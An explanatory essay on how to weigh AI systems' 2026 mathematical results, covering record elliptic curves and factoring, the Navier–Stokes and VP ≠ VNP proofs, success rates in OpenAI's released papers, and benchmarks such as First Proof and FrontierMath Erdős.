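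All of the new curves came from Elkies's technique. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, found several other surfaces that work as well as the original, which is a modest advance in method. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected a new record every week after the first announcements, which would have suggested that someone had an unpublished way to generate ever higher ranks, but the records stopped at 32. A general method would probably have raised the record much further, so the pause is good evidence that nobody, human or AI, has one yet.

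The factoring records are a similar case. RSA encryption depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted open-source factoring software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines.

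By the standard formula for the fastest published factoring method, an 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much computation to factor as an 829-bit one. Conventional software did that computation, and the agents got the software running efficiently on faster hardware. The difficulty of the record is therefore not a measure of the difficulty of the agents' task. Their work was useful, but an evaluator should compare it with other software projects. The same applies to the curves, where programs did most of the searching.

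### The origin of the Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, with speeds growing without limit, which mathematicians call blowup. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof. If all of them worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century.

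Shortly before the announcement, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had released AI-assisted proofs of blowup for simpler fluid equations. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, credits the underlying strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It works in rounds:

1. Start with a smooth flow that obeys the equations under some outside force.
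2. Add a small ripple that varies over much shorter distances. The existing flow amplifies the ripple, which takes over just before the moment of blowup.
3. Use the result as the new starting flow, and add a still finer ripple.

Each round brings the flow closer to blowup but changes the force only slightly. In the limit, the flow breaks down while the force stays smooth. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's results on similar equations had needed a force that was not completely smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant that allows a completely smooth force, and Tao thought it very likely that the variant would also work for Navier–Stokes.

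Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The agents proved a very hard theorem either way. But they also found the plan for the proof if OpenAI is right, and completed one that people had almost finished if Buckmaster is, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty people had already removed.

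Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without any outside force in November. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls their strategy one of the expected paths. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and rigorous estimates then turn it into an exact one. Even an expected strategy can be extremely hard to carry out, so the lack of a surprising idea does not make the result routine.

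### VP ≠ VNP and the use of old tools

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern the determinant and the permanent, two numbers computed from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums with one term for each way of picking one entry from every row and column, so a 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. Computers can find its determinant in a few thousand steps because the minus signs allow shortcuts, but nobody has found comparable shortcuts for the permanent.

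In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exist, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs. Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations is

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c · (log n)^(1/3))

where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. If c were 1, the bound would be n² for n = 256 and n³ for n = 2^27, or about 134 million. The exponent grows very slowly, but it has no limit, so the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power. The best known method still needs about 2^n operations, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

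In August, an AI proved a lower bound of n² log log n, which Aaronson singles out in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. That bound was barely higher than the roughly n² operations needed just to use every entry of the table. Three months later, AI systems had proved lower bounds that grow faster than any power of n.

According to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, writing on the blog Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. It settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but he describes the "compression" step before it as highly nontrivial, and that step seems to be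 the new part.

Tom Gur of Cambridge nevertheless thinks the result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, as Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. His view is compatible with Fortnow's, because familiar tools can lead to a proof that nobody knew how to build. Neither AI proof uses geometric complexity theory, a long-running research programme that aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry. The VP ≠ VNP proofs therefore did not follow a route people had planned, whereas the Navier–Stokes agents may have finished a human plan.

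The two companies' proofs also share some ideas. Neither Fortnow nor Varun Kanade of Oxford expects those ideas to be enough to resolve P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve. Fortnow points out that circuits limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary computers.

A result's importance and its method's originality can differ just as much. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, but mathematicians had not been able to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that "no one ever imagined" proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.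 Yet the paper presenting the proof describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and the originality entry in Leech and colleagues' review begins with the quotation "nothing much", followed by a question mark.

Six weeks later, Alpöge's model proved the generalized hypothesis in an enormous Lean file with no human-readable version. Tao's first impression is that the proof uses the full power of several modern theories. Mathematicians will have to extract the argument from the file before they can judge which steps are new.

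### Answers that experts did not expect

A model might seem to settle an open question by repeating the prevailing opinion and finding a proof for it. AI settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a 2009 question about quantum computing, in November, and Aaronson (2026) notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the answer was the one most specialists expected.

Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes about n³ steps, so doubling n means eight times the work. Strassen showed in the late 1960s that seven times is enough, but the lowest possible exponent remained unknown. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that it was 2, which would mean four times the work. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4, or about 4.8 times the work. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a proof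 of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP.

When an AI proves a result that contradicts expert opinion, copying becomes a much less plausible explanation. The problem may have been easier than experts thought, or the AI more capable, and one case can't show which. Predictions of what AI can do have been unreliable too. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, Howlett's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reported that new results challenged AI's promise in fluid equations.

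How long a problem has been open is an even poorer guide to its difficulty than expert opinion. The US National Security Agency supplied unexplained "seed" numbers for an encryption standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) describes how an internal Claude model traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. The puzzle lasted a quarter of a century mainly because people had looked in the wrong place, following an employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

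By contrast, people had worked hard on fast algorithms for minimum spanning trees, the networks of lowest total weight that connect a set of points. Aaronson's wife, Dana, spent about two years on the problem. In November 2026 three computer scientists published the first non-random algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual input from people, but they checked and simplified the solution themselves. Solving this problem is better evidence than solving an equally old one that few people had tried.

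### Failures behind the successes

In a 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao listed four weaknesses of using solved open problems as evidence of AI ability. Companies usually report only their successes, they often don't disclose costs, people may have guided the system, and parts of the solution may already exist in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise these weaknesses in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody can tell when AI first became able to solve them.

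OpenAI answered some of these objections with its October 6 release of 722 papers on 372 results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9 percent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers 63 percent of the 372 problems fully solved, which lowers the rate for full solutions to about 6 percent. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent, but on a different set of problems, so the drop is not evidence that the model got worse.

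Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. That limits the room for human guidance, although OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. If each failed attempt used as much, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. The zeta function result did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more.

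These numbers allow a rough test of whether prominent problems are harder for AI. Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent proofs among the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. That 18 percent success rate is twice the rate for all 4,000 problems. More famous problems may have more published work for a model to build on. The ranking may also reflect importance more than difficulty. In either case, the number of famous problems solved is a poor measure of how hard a problem AI can solve.

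OpenAI could learn more by giving the same model fresh attempts at the roughly 3,600 problems it failed, as a baseline for later models. It would have to do this before the solutions are published and enter training data. Tao (2026) raised a related concern days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, warning that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further mathematical advances.

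### Problem sets fixed in advance

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford started First Proof, a test built from unseen research problems, because many celebrated AI demonstrations did not match his experience as a mathematician. He told Harvard (2026) that companies often recast research questions into forms that current AI can answer.

The rules of the first round, in February 2026, barred mathematical help from people, but Scientific American reports that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues with people. OpenAI's models received "expert feedback", and the company believed that six of its ten solutions were probably correct. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model in the second round scored 6 out of 10, below the level of top mathematicians. With ten problems, a 95 percent interval for that score runs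 from 31 to 83 percent. The score also dates from June, before the major results of the autumn.

*FrontierMath Erdős* comes closer to testing whether AI systems learn to solve harder problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom looked for the most interesting and difficult of 652 problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026, and chose 68. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and for no more than $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none.

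The score is low partly because of how the problems were selected. OpenAI had announced solutions to several Erdős problems on August 1, and problems solved by then could not be included. Bloom also favoured difficult ones, so the score is a poor guide to how AI would do on an average open problem. Two solutions are also too few to separate GPT-6 Astra clearly from its competitors. The 95 percent interval is about 1 to 10 percent for two successes in 68, and 0 to 5 percent for none.

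The set will become more useful as later models attempt it, because each new solution will solve a problem that people had left open and that the first five systems had mostly failed to solve under known conditions. But the budget is fixed in dollars, so falling prices alone will give later models more attempts. Evaluators can check whether the extra attempts explain new solutions by rerunning GPT-6 Astra with as many attempts as $300 buys at that time.
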